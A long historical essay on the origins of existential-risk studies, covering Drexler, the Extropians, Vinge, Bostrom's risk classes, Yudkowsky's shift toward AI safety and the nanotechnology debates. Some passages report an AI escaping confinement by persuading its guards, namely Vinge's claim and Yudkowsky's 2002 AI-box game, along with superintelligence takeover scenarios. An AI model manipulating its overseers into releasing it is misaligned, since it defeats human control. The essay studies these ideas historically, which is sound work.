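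Drexler saw two routes to general AI. Programmers might work out how to write it, but he thought this would need new science and was therefore "beyond firm projection". Engineers with molecular machines might instead map a brain and build a copy in electronics, without understanding how it thought. He estimated that such a copy would run about a million times faster than the original, so it could do a year's thinking in roughly half a minute.

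He also warned that advanced AI "could maneuver people out of existence", though it could instead help them build a better world. He did not think anyone could stop its development, because a country that gave up the research would only let others take the lead, and a world government strong enough to prevent it everywhere would be terrifying too.

AI advanced before assemblers did, through learning programs that ran on ordinary chips, although on this evidence a careful reader in 1986 would have thought assemblers more likely than AI. Systems that converse fluently also arrived before any that could design an airliner unaided. Drexler's method favoured the technology whose physics he understood best, which was a poor guide to the order in which technologies would arrive.

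### The Foresight Institute

Drexler had written that people's chances would improve if "a sound set of ideas" was already spreading when the public noticed nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Archives* quotes this passage to explain why the institute began. The institute published a newsletter and, from 1989, held conferences.

The first conference took place on 27 to 29 October 1989 in a Palo Alto hotel, after an earthquake ten days earlier had forced it out of Stanford. Foresight Institute's *1989* reports that 150 invited people from three continents attended, including researchers from IBM, AT&T Bell Labs and the University of Tokyo. Some talks covered technical work, such as quantum transistors and pinning single molecules to a surface. Other speakers dealt with consequences. Ralph Merkle discussed how to control self-replicating machines, the economist Gordon Tullock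 discussed economic effects, and the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued for open research over secrecy. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who would publish a famous warning about such technologies in 2000, asked what anyone could do with a trillion processors.

That account comes from the institute, but MIT Technology Review also reports about 150 participants, and says that more than half of the talks were on topics such as policy and the theory of computation. So the meeting was partly a scientific conference and partly a discussion of what the science might lead to. Drexler opened by telling the audience that the United States had to join in or risk falling behind, a message that was hard to reconcile with the warnings. People who later warned about AI while building it would face the same difficulty.

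*Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) described a "cult of Nanotechnology" with Drexler's book as its manifesto, and traced the cult to a study group that had debated what would happen if tiny robots got out of control. The enthusiasts were indeed close-knit, and the internet helped bring them together. In April 1989, for example, a moderator at Rutgers University reposted the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) to sci.nanotech, a discussion group on Usenet, an early network of public message boards.

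### The Extropians

Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. Extropy was their word for the opposite of entropy, meaning the growth of order, intelligence and life. The Extropians wanted people to live far longer, improve their minds and eventually leave Earth. Their principles included boundless expansion and "spontaneous order", a phrase from free-market economics. Many members distrusted government.

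Robin Hanson, who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before becoming an economist, wrote for the magazine and argued on the list. So did the cryptographer Hal Finney, who later received the first bitcoin payment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager in Chicago who had left school, joined in 1996. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom joined in the 1990s and that Sandberg, whom he later hired at Oxford, was also a member. Yudkowsky attended a workshop at Oxford, and Drexler eventually became a senior researcher at the institute.

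Members discussed freezing the dead for later revival, electronic money, and whether a copy of a person's mind in a computer would still be that person. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) asked what such copies would do to the economy:

1. Once one skilled worker's mind is running in a computer, an employer can copy it cheaply.
2. Employers will keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than its hardware costs.
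3. Competition among the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of that hardware.
4. People who live by their labour can no longer support themselves, while those who own capital may become very rich.

Each step of the argument is ordinary economics, but the result is strange because the workers can multiply like Drexler's replicators. The argument depends on scanned minds arriving before other forms of AI, a condition stated in the title.

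Two years later Hanson gave the list a reason to worry about extinction. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, though there are a great many planets. Hanson argued that at least one of the steps between a suitable planet and a civilisation that spreads among the stars must therefore be very hard, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. If life and intelligence start easily, the hard step is more likely to lie ahead of humanity. The argument does not identify the obstacle, and it fails if advanced civilisations exist but stay hidden.

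Public archives preserve much of what members wrote from 1996 on, so this is one of the few parts of the history that does not depend on people's memories. The archives also contain a racist message that Bostrom sent in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023.

Beard and Torres trace the first wave of existential risk studies to a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, and the list introduced some of the people involved to each other. But it attracted people who already thought AI was important. Hanson had already worked on AI, and Bostrom had studied it at university. The list also made their views less independent. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky later warned about superintelligence, they drew on arguments they had shared for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view separately.

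Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom explains that they wanted a movement open to all political views and more acceptable to academics, without the cultishness that critics had seen in earlier groups. The association's founding declaration said it would be tragic if fear of technology prevented its benefits, or if a disaster or war involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life.

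### Vinge and Bostrom set dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the Extropians much of their language for talking about machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the singularity. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a piece on the subject in Omni from January 1983, although the blog Afflictor credits the 1993 essay with coining the word in this sense.

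Vinge's core argument was Good's intelligence explosion, but he added other ways it could begin. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He preferred the routes that kept people involved.

Vinge was much more worried than Good had been. He listed human extinction among the possible results, and he did not think anyone could keep a superhuman machine confined, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its guards would talk its way out. He also thought that competition made the singularity impossible to prevent, though people could still influence how it began. But if nobody can foresee what such minds will do, it is hard to know which starting conditions would help.

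The Extropians argued about whether people could predict anything about far greater minds. One participant argued that animals understand enough about people to survive near them, even though they can't follow human thought. Similarly, people might predict a few simple things about far greater minds, perhaps from general principles such as selection and evolution. Much of the later work on AI risk depends on a version of this argument, because it involves inferring what almost any advanced agent would want.

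Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. He multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a lower estimate of 10¹⁴, based on the retina. The fastest computers of the time performed about 10¹². If their speed doubled every twelve to eighteen months, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

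Supercomputers passed those marks in 2005 and 2018, so the hardware forecast was good. Software was the harder part, and Bostrom expected programmers to solve it by imitating how brains learn. He argued that superintelligence could arrive within the first third of the century, though he put the chance of it arriving by 2033 at less than half. Bostrom wrote little about danger in the paper, but he expected people to build such machines even if nobody could guarantee that they would never harm anyone. His warning about a badly programmed superintelligence came four years later.

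### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote as a teenager, he supposed that computer speeds double after every two years of research, and asked what would happen once computers did the research themselves. The first doubling would take two years. The computers would then think twice as fast, so the next doublings would take one year, six months, three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point progress would in theory become infinitely fast. The argument has the same weakness as Good's, that the remaining problems may get harder, and it also assumes that factories speed up as much as the computers do.

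Yudkowsky wanted this to happen soon, partly because he feared that people would destroy themselves with Drexler's assemblers unless something wiser arrived first. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote around the beginning of 2000, treated AI as a race against nanotechnology.

His other reason was philosophical. He argued that if life has an objective purpose, a superintelligence will be better than people at finding it, and if life has none, nothing is lost by building one. This leaves out the possibility that people's wishes matter even if life has no objective purpose. It also assumes that a machine that discovered what was right would want to do it.

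Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who supplied early funding. The institute's own history dates the founding to July 2000, in Atlanta. Some accounts say 2005, probably because the institute moved to Silicon Valley that year. Its original purpose was to build an AI that could improve itself rather than to work on safety, and its founders expected great benefits for humanity.

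The change took about three years, and the main evidence for it is a series of essays Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. He recalls that in 2000 he began to ask what a machine should do if there were no objective morality to discover. He considered this unlikely but thought a thorough designer should plan for it. That meant working out how to give a machine goals, which he found much harder than he had expected.

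*Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length text the institute published in 2001, shows Yudkowsky's views partway through a change. It was about how to make an AI benevolent, but he was still fairly confident that a well-designed system would correct its makers' mistakes. By his own account, he gave up this confidence in 2002 and 2003. He came to see an AI as a process that steers the world towards whatever goal it has, and realised that very few possible goals would leave room for people and that greater intelligence would not make a machine kind. He concluded that he might have killed everyone if his earlier plans had succeeded.

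He wrote the 2008 essays to teach readers about errors in reasoning, which gave him some incentive to make his change of mind seem neater than it was. But the 2001 text supports his account of a gradual change, and he is unusually critical of himself in the essays.

Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim about confinement. In 2002 he played an AI locked in a computer, while a volunteer who had vowed not to release it talked to him by text for at least two hours. Two volunteers in turn let the AI out. He never published the conversations, so nobody can tell whether his methods would work on a trained guard, or on anyone with more at stake than a small bet.

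The institute still wanted to build an advanced AI, but it now thought that someone had to solve the problem of the AI's goals first, and that other researchers who ignored the problem endangered everyone. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes agreed. He didn't know how to write this as a program, and warned readers not to treat it as a finished design. Some years later the institute switched from developing software to mathematical research on the problem.

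## 2000 to 2005: The idea of existential risk

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and one of the computer industry's best-known engineers, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of Wired. He proposed giving up some of the research that might lead to a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky still wanted as soon as possible. Markoff (2000) noted the day the magazine went on sale that such warnings usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. But Joy had developed an early version of the Unix operating system, and that same month he had a cheerful cover article in Fortune about the industry's near future.

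### Joy's proposal and the replies

Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared a designed disease that kills selectively, tiny self-replicating machines, and superintelligent robots that compete with people for resources. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, so only states have built them. But for the new technologies, Joy wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", and a small group or even one person might cause a disaster. A single release could be enough to cause one, because whatever was released would copy itself. He also expected these technologies to be harder to control because companies rather than armies were developing most of them.

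His remedy was "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which meant not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. The precedent is weak because the United States continued to study biology after giving up the weapons, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. Joy himself told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial development.

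The essay drew a lot of attention. Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, mentioned a CNN interview and forums at the Aspen Institute, and The Register (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on Joy's quotation from the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. Most replies rejected relinquishment, but they disagreed about whether the danger was real.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought it was, and had helped bring it to Joy's attention. But Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that banning a whole field would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs. For example, the Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle had suggested replicators that must get all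 their instructions from a secure central server, so that a stray machine could not multiply.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. He thought the harm from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but expected people to respond far more vigorously to something lethal. The comparison is still weak, because programmers learned to stop viruses by dealing with many of them, and people might not get a second chance to stop a lethal replicator.

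John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both worked with Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy had overlooked how society shapes technology. Futurists in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear generator in every home, and protesters, regulators and worried neighbours had helped prevent it. Brown and Duguid also pointed to consumer boycotts of genetically modified food. They accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the later steps on a path as trivial once someone has taken the first. They thought useful nanotechnology was probably decades away and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language. They have been right so far about assemblers, but were proved wrong about language after roughly twenty years.

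Brown and Duguid's argument works well for commercial products, because a company needs customers and permits, but less well for Joy's lone attacker, who needs neither. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they conceded that self-replication posed a profound challenge, but thought that tunnel vision led people to overestimate the threats and underestimate the solutions.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran a large computer science laboratory at MIT, also rejected relinquishment, partly because he doubted that faster chips would lead to smarter machines. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) called this doubt shortsighted. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, written by a philosopher, criticized Joy for ignoring people who had already thought deeply about these technologies. Some of those people were on the transhumanist mailing lists, and one of them soon published a more systematic account.

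### Two books on the end of the world

Joy took his estimate of the risk of extinction from the Canadian philosopher John Leslie, whose book *The End of the World* (1996) covered nuclear war, disease, pollution, nanotechnology, physics experiments and intelligent machines. Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent. He also defended the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which implies that people should expect extinction sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests.

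As a simplified example, suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that the ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a probability of 1 per cent. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If you are like a random draw from everyone who will ever live, you are 1,000 times as likely to be roughly the 100 billionth person under the smaller total as under the larger one. This changes the odds of the smaller total from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which raises its probability from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

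The disputed step is treating yourself as a random draw from a group that includes people not yet born. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory, but that some conditions for applying it to humanity's situation did not hold.

Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) reached more people. Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote about engineered diseases, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and accidents in particle physics. He gave present civilisation even odds of surviving until 2100, which is a different question from Leslie's. He did not derive the figure from a model or from separate estimates for each danger, so a reader can't work out why he chose 50 per cent over 20. He also bet that a biological attack or accident would kill a million people by 2020. Whether he was right depends on whether the virus that causes Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which nobody has settled.

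### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom, then at Yale, presented an early version of his paper on existential risks at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. In a post preserved as Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that the paper might become a white paper for the institute. It appeared in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed journal that transhumanists had started. He thanked Joy for discussions, and Robin Hanson and Brian Atkins for comments.

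Leslie and Rees were mainly concerned with extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom's wider definition also included futures in which nobody dies suddenly. He sorted existential risks into four classes by how they end. The table uses his word "posthuman" for a society of enhanced beings with longer lives and much greater mental and physical abilities.

| Class | Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|---|
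| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nanotechnological weapons, nuclear war, an engineered virus |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman world exists but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind takes over, or a superintelligence pursues faulty goals |
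| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition eliminates minds that spend time on anything unproductive |

The whimper is the least familiar of these. Bostrom reasoned that uploaded minds and machines could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than animals. Minds that spent some of their resources on play or art would fall behind minds that spent everything on growth. Eventually there might be a productive civilisation in which nobody enjoyed anything, or nobody was conscious at all. He thought that preventing this might require a single authority over everyone, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

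Three of the four classes mention posthumanity, so they depend on Bostrom's transhumanism. A peaceful society that lasted a million years without enhancing anyone could count as a crunch. Someone who considers such a society a success can still accept what he wrote about bangs.

He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely they were to cause extinction, though he meant the order mainly as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that people live in a computer simulation and whoever runs it turns it off. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. Asteroids and runaway global warming came near the bottom.

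AI was more important in the paper as a whole than its fourth place suggests, and nanotechnology led only one of the four lists. Machine intelligence also appears among the shrieks, where a small group might use the first superintelligence to impose its values on everyone, and it contributes to the main whimper. Bostrom considered shrieks quite probable and crunches much less likely than bangs.

Bostrom described direct and indirect methods of estimating the total risk. In the direct method, a researcher gives each kind of disaster a probability and subtracts the sum from one to get the chance of success. One indirect method is to consider what the absence of visible aliens implies about how long civilisations last. He did not publish a calculation using either kind of method. His "subjective opinion" was that a figure below 25 per cent would be misguided, and he gave no date by which the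 disaster would happen. The figure therefore has much the same weakness as Rees's. It is also hard to compare with Rees's and Leslie's figures, because the three men were estimating different events over different periods.

### Which risks to reduce, and how

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, for people who want to help humanity as a whole. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Someone following it would choose a project that raises the chance of an okay outcome from 75 to 76 per cent over one that leaves the chance at 75 per cent but makes life much more pleasant if things go well.

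Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, a rule for choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Since nobody can rule out extinction, the worst result of every action includes it, so people following maximin should enjoy themselves while they can. Maxipok avoids this absurd conclusion, but it treats all okay outcomes as equally good, and Bostrom warned that people also have other moral aims.

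He agreed with Joy's critics that some people would break a ban on a profitable technology, and with destructive replicators a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could affect the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he called differential technological development. In biology, for instance, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay work that helps people make weapons. Joy later moved in a similar direction. He joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which set up a $200 million fund for pandemic and biological defence in 2006.

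It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom's paper describes Australian researchers who accidentally produced a mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. The virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A funder who saw only the proposal would have classed the research as pest control. Bostrom also judged that developments which help attackers and defenders equally are good if "responsible" countries make them, but most countries consider themselves responsible.

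He listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, which now looks surprising. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help reduce other dangers. It could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first dangerous nanotech replicators and an effective defence against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he preferred superintelligence to come first. That conclusion holds only if someone can build a superintelligence safely in time. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI for more on how a superintelligence might go wrong.

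Bostrom also argued in the paper that if a country refused to regulate assemblers when their spread would probably destroy humanity, other states should threaten it and, as a last resort, attack it before it had done any violence. He said they should use no more force than necessary and suggested compensating the country's people. But governments would have to act on a forecast, since waiting for proof might be fatal, and a mistaken forecast could start a war over a machine that would never have worked.

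### Astronomical waste

Maxipok is the rule that survival comes first. A second paper, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), tried to show how much is at stake by estimating how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once.
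2. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling these stars means that 10²³ lives never happen. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so this is more than ten trillion lives a second.
3. Simulated people would need less room. A star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a brain might need 10¹⁷, which allows 10²⁵ minds for each star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. The loss is then around 10²⁹ lives a second.

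Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Suppose that the settled stars would support people for a billion years. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would add ten million years' worth of lives in expectation, and a delay of ten million years would lose no more than that. Galaxies last for billions of years and no realistic policy would cause a delay of millions, so even a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than getting there sooner. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, as EA Forum's *astronomical waste* notes, although Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from delay.

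Up to this point the argument consists of astronomy, guesses about technology and arithmetic. It becomes a moral argument when Bostrom counts a happy life that never begins as a loss of value. His conclusion follows from any view, utilitarian or not, on which possible people count, each person's welfare counts in full however many others exist, and welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. He thought the conclusion would still hold if the last two conditions were loosened somewhat.

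Narveson rejects this step, because he holds that there is no duty to create happy people. Philosophers call such views person-affecting, because they imply that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and an empty galaxy is bad for nobody. In the version that Bostrom considered, people have duties mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. Including those who will exist anyway adds little reason to plan far ahead, because any major policy changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. Most people living in 300 years will owe their existence to earlier policies, so they can't easily complain that those policies made them worse off.

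Extinction would still be terrible for the people alive when it happens. Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people, or 240 billion years of life in total. He judged this loss to be roughly as large as those from poverty, hunger and disease, which made extinction a very important concern but not an overriding one.

If only people now alive count, the size of the risk matters much more. A project that cuts the chance of extinction in the near future by one in a million saves 6,000 existing lives in expectation, compared with 500 million lives using Carl Sagan's count of future people. A cut of one in a thousand saves six million existing lives, which few charities could match. So people who think the danger is high and close have good reason to work on it even if they care only about those now alive. The case for working on a danger that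 is small or centuries away depends on also counting people who might exist in the future.

Bostrom added a more speculative reply. He thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some people then alive would live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, perhaps for billions of years of experience. That chance might make survival astronomically valuable even on a person-affecting view. But speed would matter too, because those people might die of old age while others made the technology safe. This reply depends on multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous benefit, and the same method could make many unlikely projects look urgent.

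### How nanotechnology lost its place

While Bostrom was ranking nanotechnology first, governments were starting to spend heavily on a different kind of research that was also called nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and its annual budget passed a billion dollars within five years. The money paid for research on materials, electronics and medicine at very small scales, and almost none of it went towards Drexler's assemblers.

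Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, was one of the programme's leading supporters. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold several neighbouring atoms at once, but its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because some atoms would bond to them and could not be released.

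Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes build proteins without them. When the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they need water and can't make steel or silicon chips. He asked what would do their job in a dry machine. Drexler answered that mechanical arms and conveyors would position the molecules. Smalley thought this had the same problem as the fingers, because pushing two molecules together does not make them react the way you want.

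Smalley first objected to a design Drexler did not advocate, but his later question about water identified a real gap between ribosomes and the dry machines Drexler wanted. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children". He had read thirty school essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half of the pupils thought self-replicating robots were possible.

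In a law that President Bush signed two days after the debate appeared, Congress asked the National Research Council to study self-replicating machines, among other subjects. It also asked for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. An earlier version of the bill had said "molecular manufacturing", which is much closer to Drexler's idea. The council reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and it recommended experiments. Drexler believed the programme's leaders had pushed his ideas aside because frightening stories threatened their funding. They did have that incentive, but he also had a reason to prefer this explanation to the alternative, which was that chemists found him unconvincing.

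The British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2003, after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The study appeared in July 2004 and dealt with grey goo in an annex. The academies found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes that workers might breathe in, a danger toxicologists could study with existing materials and animals. They recommended that regulators treat these as new substances and that people avoid releasing them until more was known.

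Drexler had changed his mind about the accident by then. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix described a small factory in which each machine is fixed in place and makes parts for the next. None of the machines could survive and copy itself outside the factory. Someone would therefore have to build a runaway replicator deliberately, which would be difficult. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". But he and Phoenix warned that such factories could produce new weapons quickly and in huge numbers.

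Drexler's change of mind should have made little difference to Bostrom's ranking. Bostrom had put accidental grey goo only sixth, because engineers could avoid self-replication or make the machines depend on a rare chemical. His greatest worry was deliberate misuse, and Drexler had not withdrawn his warning about that. But the public knew nanotechnology mainly through grey goo, and once the scenario's inventor had disowned it, the subject was harder to raise without seeming out of date.

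The lack of progress probably mattered more. Nobody came close to building an assembler, so researchers who worried about one had no new results to study. Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book still included a chapter on molecular nanotechnology, but the field had no growing industry behind it. Those who expected superintelligence to come first could also treat assemblers as one of the things it might invent, and work on superintelligence instead.

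Nanotechnology lost priority even though no one had shown that Drexler's machines were impossible or would be safe. It made sense to put more effort into dangers that seemed closer, but a working assembler would raise most of the questions Bostrom asked in 2002 again.

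## 2005 to 2010: The first university institute and its methods

John Leslie, Martin Rees and Nick Bostrom had all written about human extinction alongside other academic work. In 2005 a gift to Oxford from the computing entrepreneur James Martin allowed a few people there to study such questions full-time. Ough puts the gift at over £70 million, the largest the university had then received. Oxford used it to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for three years.

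### Three researchers and a wide brief

Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, and put his case to the university's fundraising office. The School's other institutes each worked on a specific problem, while Bostrom's was to look for long-term issues that went beyond any one of them. In April 2006 he called its agenda "opportunistic", meaning that staff would pick questions that they could analyse and whose answers would help humanity most. The School's leaders wanted to know how the research could change anything outside the university.

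The institute could afford three researchers besides Bostrom. Bostrom told Ough that he had wanted "brainpower especially", and people willing to work in areas without a clear method. Anders Sandberg, one of the three, had to convince a panel from the philosophy faculty. He explained some neuroscience and mentioned that he could design websites. Sandberg recalls that having to satisfy outside panel members limited whom the institute could hire.

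The need for grants and academic respectability also affected what the staff wrote. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books. Some of this work was for the European Union's enhancement project. Members worried that the range of topics looked unfocused. In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, one of them explained that without enough private donations "we have to chase academic funding pots". The comment was written while the institute still depended on such grants, so it supports Sandberg's much later account of why staff wrote about topics they cared less about.

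The work on enhancement produced arguments that other philosophers took up. One was the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord published in the journal *Ethics* in 2006. It applies to people who think it would be bad to raise average intelligence. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they must believe that the present average is about the best possible, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, they may simply prefer whatever already exists. There can be good explanations, such as that a change in either direction would be disruptive, so the test shifts the burden of proof without settling the question.

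### The book and conference of 2008

In 2008, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. Only one of its 22 chapters is about AI. Others cover supervolcanoes, comets, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI, and another on the mistakes people make when they judge large risks. He distinguished two ways a well-meant AI project could fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders make what they intended, but it is the wrong thing to make. In a technical failure, the machine does not do what its builders think it does. He illustrated the second with a story, possibly untrue, about an army that trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The program did well in tests, but only because the photographs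 with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones.

The institute also held a conference on global catastrophic risks that July. AI was again one of several topics, and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. Attendees filled in an informal survey of the dangers. The conference brought together people who had mostly studied one hazard each, and Sandberg considers it an important milestone in forming an academic community.

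These specialists had different kinds of evidence. Astronomers could count asteroids and craters, while Yudkowsky was writing about a machine that nobody had built. Comparing the two dangers required estimating the probability of something that had never happened, and members of the institute spent much of their time working out how to do this.

### What people can learn from having survived

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-destroying disasters are extremely rare. Because of observation selection effects, people would find a long, unbroken history behind them even if most planets were destroyed quickly and theirs had been extraordinarily lucky.

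The remedy is to look for evidence that does not depend on people's survival. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Bostrom pointed out that the other planets in the solar system still have normal masses after 4.6 billion years. None has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. People could still have existed if Mars had been destroyed, so its survival is better evidence than Earth's.

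This does not work for vacuum decay, in which space itself would drop to a lower energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and live. For this case they used the date at which Earth formed:

1. Suppose vacuum decay destroys any given region of space at a constant rate, on average once every *τ* years.
2. The chance that a region still exists *t* years after the Big Bang is then e^(−*t*/*τ*).
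3. If *τ* is short, few regions last long, and nearly all observers live on planets that formed early.
4. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late.
5. If *τ* were less than 1.1 billion years, observers would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding themselves on a planet that formed so late.

Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the annual risk from natural disasters of this kind is at most about one in a billion. A group of physicists had estimated that natural particle collisions would set off such disasters at least a thousand times as often as collisions in an accelerator. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than about one in a trillion, which they called "reassuringly small".

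Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the second step includes dangers to a planet that does not exist yet. An asteroid can't destroy Earth before Earth has formed, so the date it formed is not evidence about the danger from asteroids. Kent is right about asteroids and most of the other disasters, but vacuum decay would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument for that case.

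Kent's criticism of the accelerator figure is harder to answer. The physicists had also said that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the natural disasters might be only ten times as frequent as the artificial ones, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion. Kent also argued that even one in a trillion was not reassuring. It amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year among six billion people, but 500 a year using Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people.

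A similar problem arises with disasters that people sometimes survive. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that past frequencies understate the risk of the deadliest ones. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some long period, and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one and survive, and 45 have one that kills everyone. Only 5 of the 55 worlds that still have people, or about 9 per cent, have had an eruption. People who took this as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of five and a half.

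If the chance of a disaster is *P* and the chance of surviving it is *Q*, the proportion of surviving worlds with such a disaster in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). This proportion falls to zero as *Q* does. The "shadow" is the set of disasters missing from the record because nobody would have survived them to read it.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas replied that this reasoning neglects a base rate, because survival is itself evidence. The same numbers illustrate his objection. A quiet past occurs in 50 of 100 worlds where the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent, and in 90 of 100 worlds where it is 10 per cent, so people with a quiet past have good reason to believe the lower figure. The evidence looks weak only if we count just the worlds with survivors, because a quiet past then occurs in 50 out of 55 worlds in the first case and 90 out of 91 in the second.

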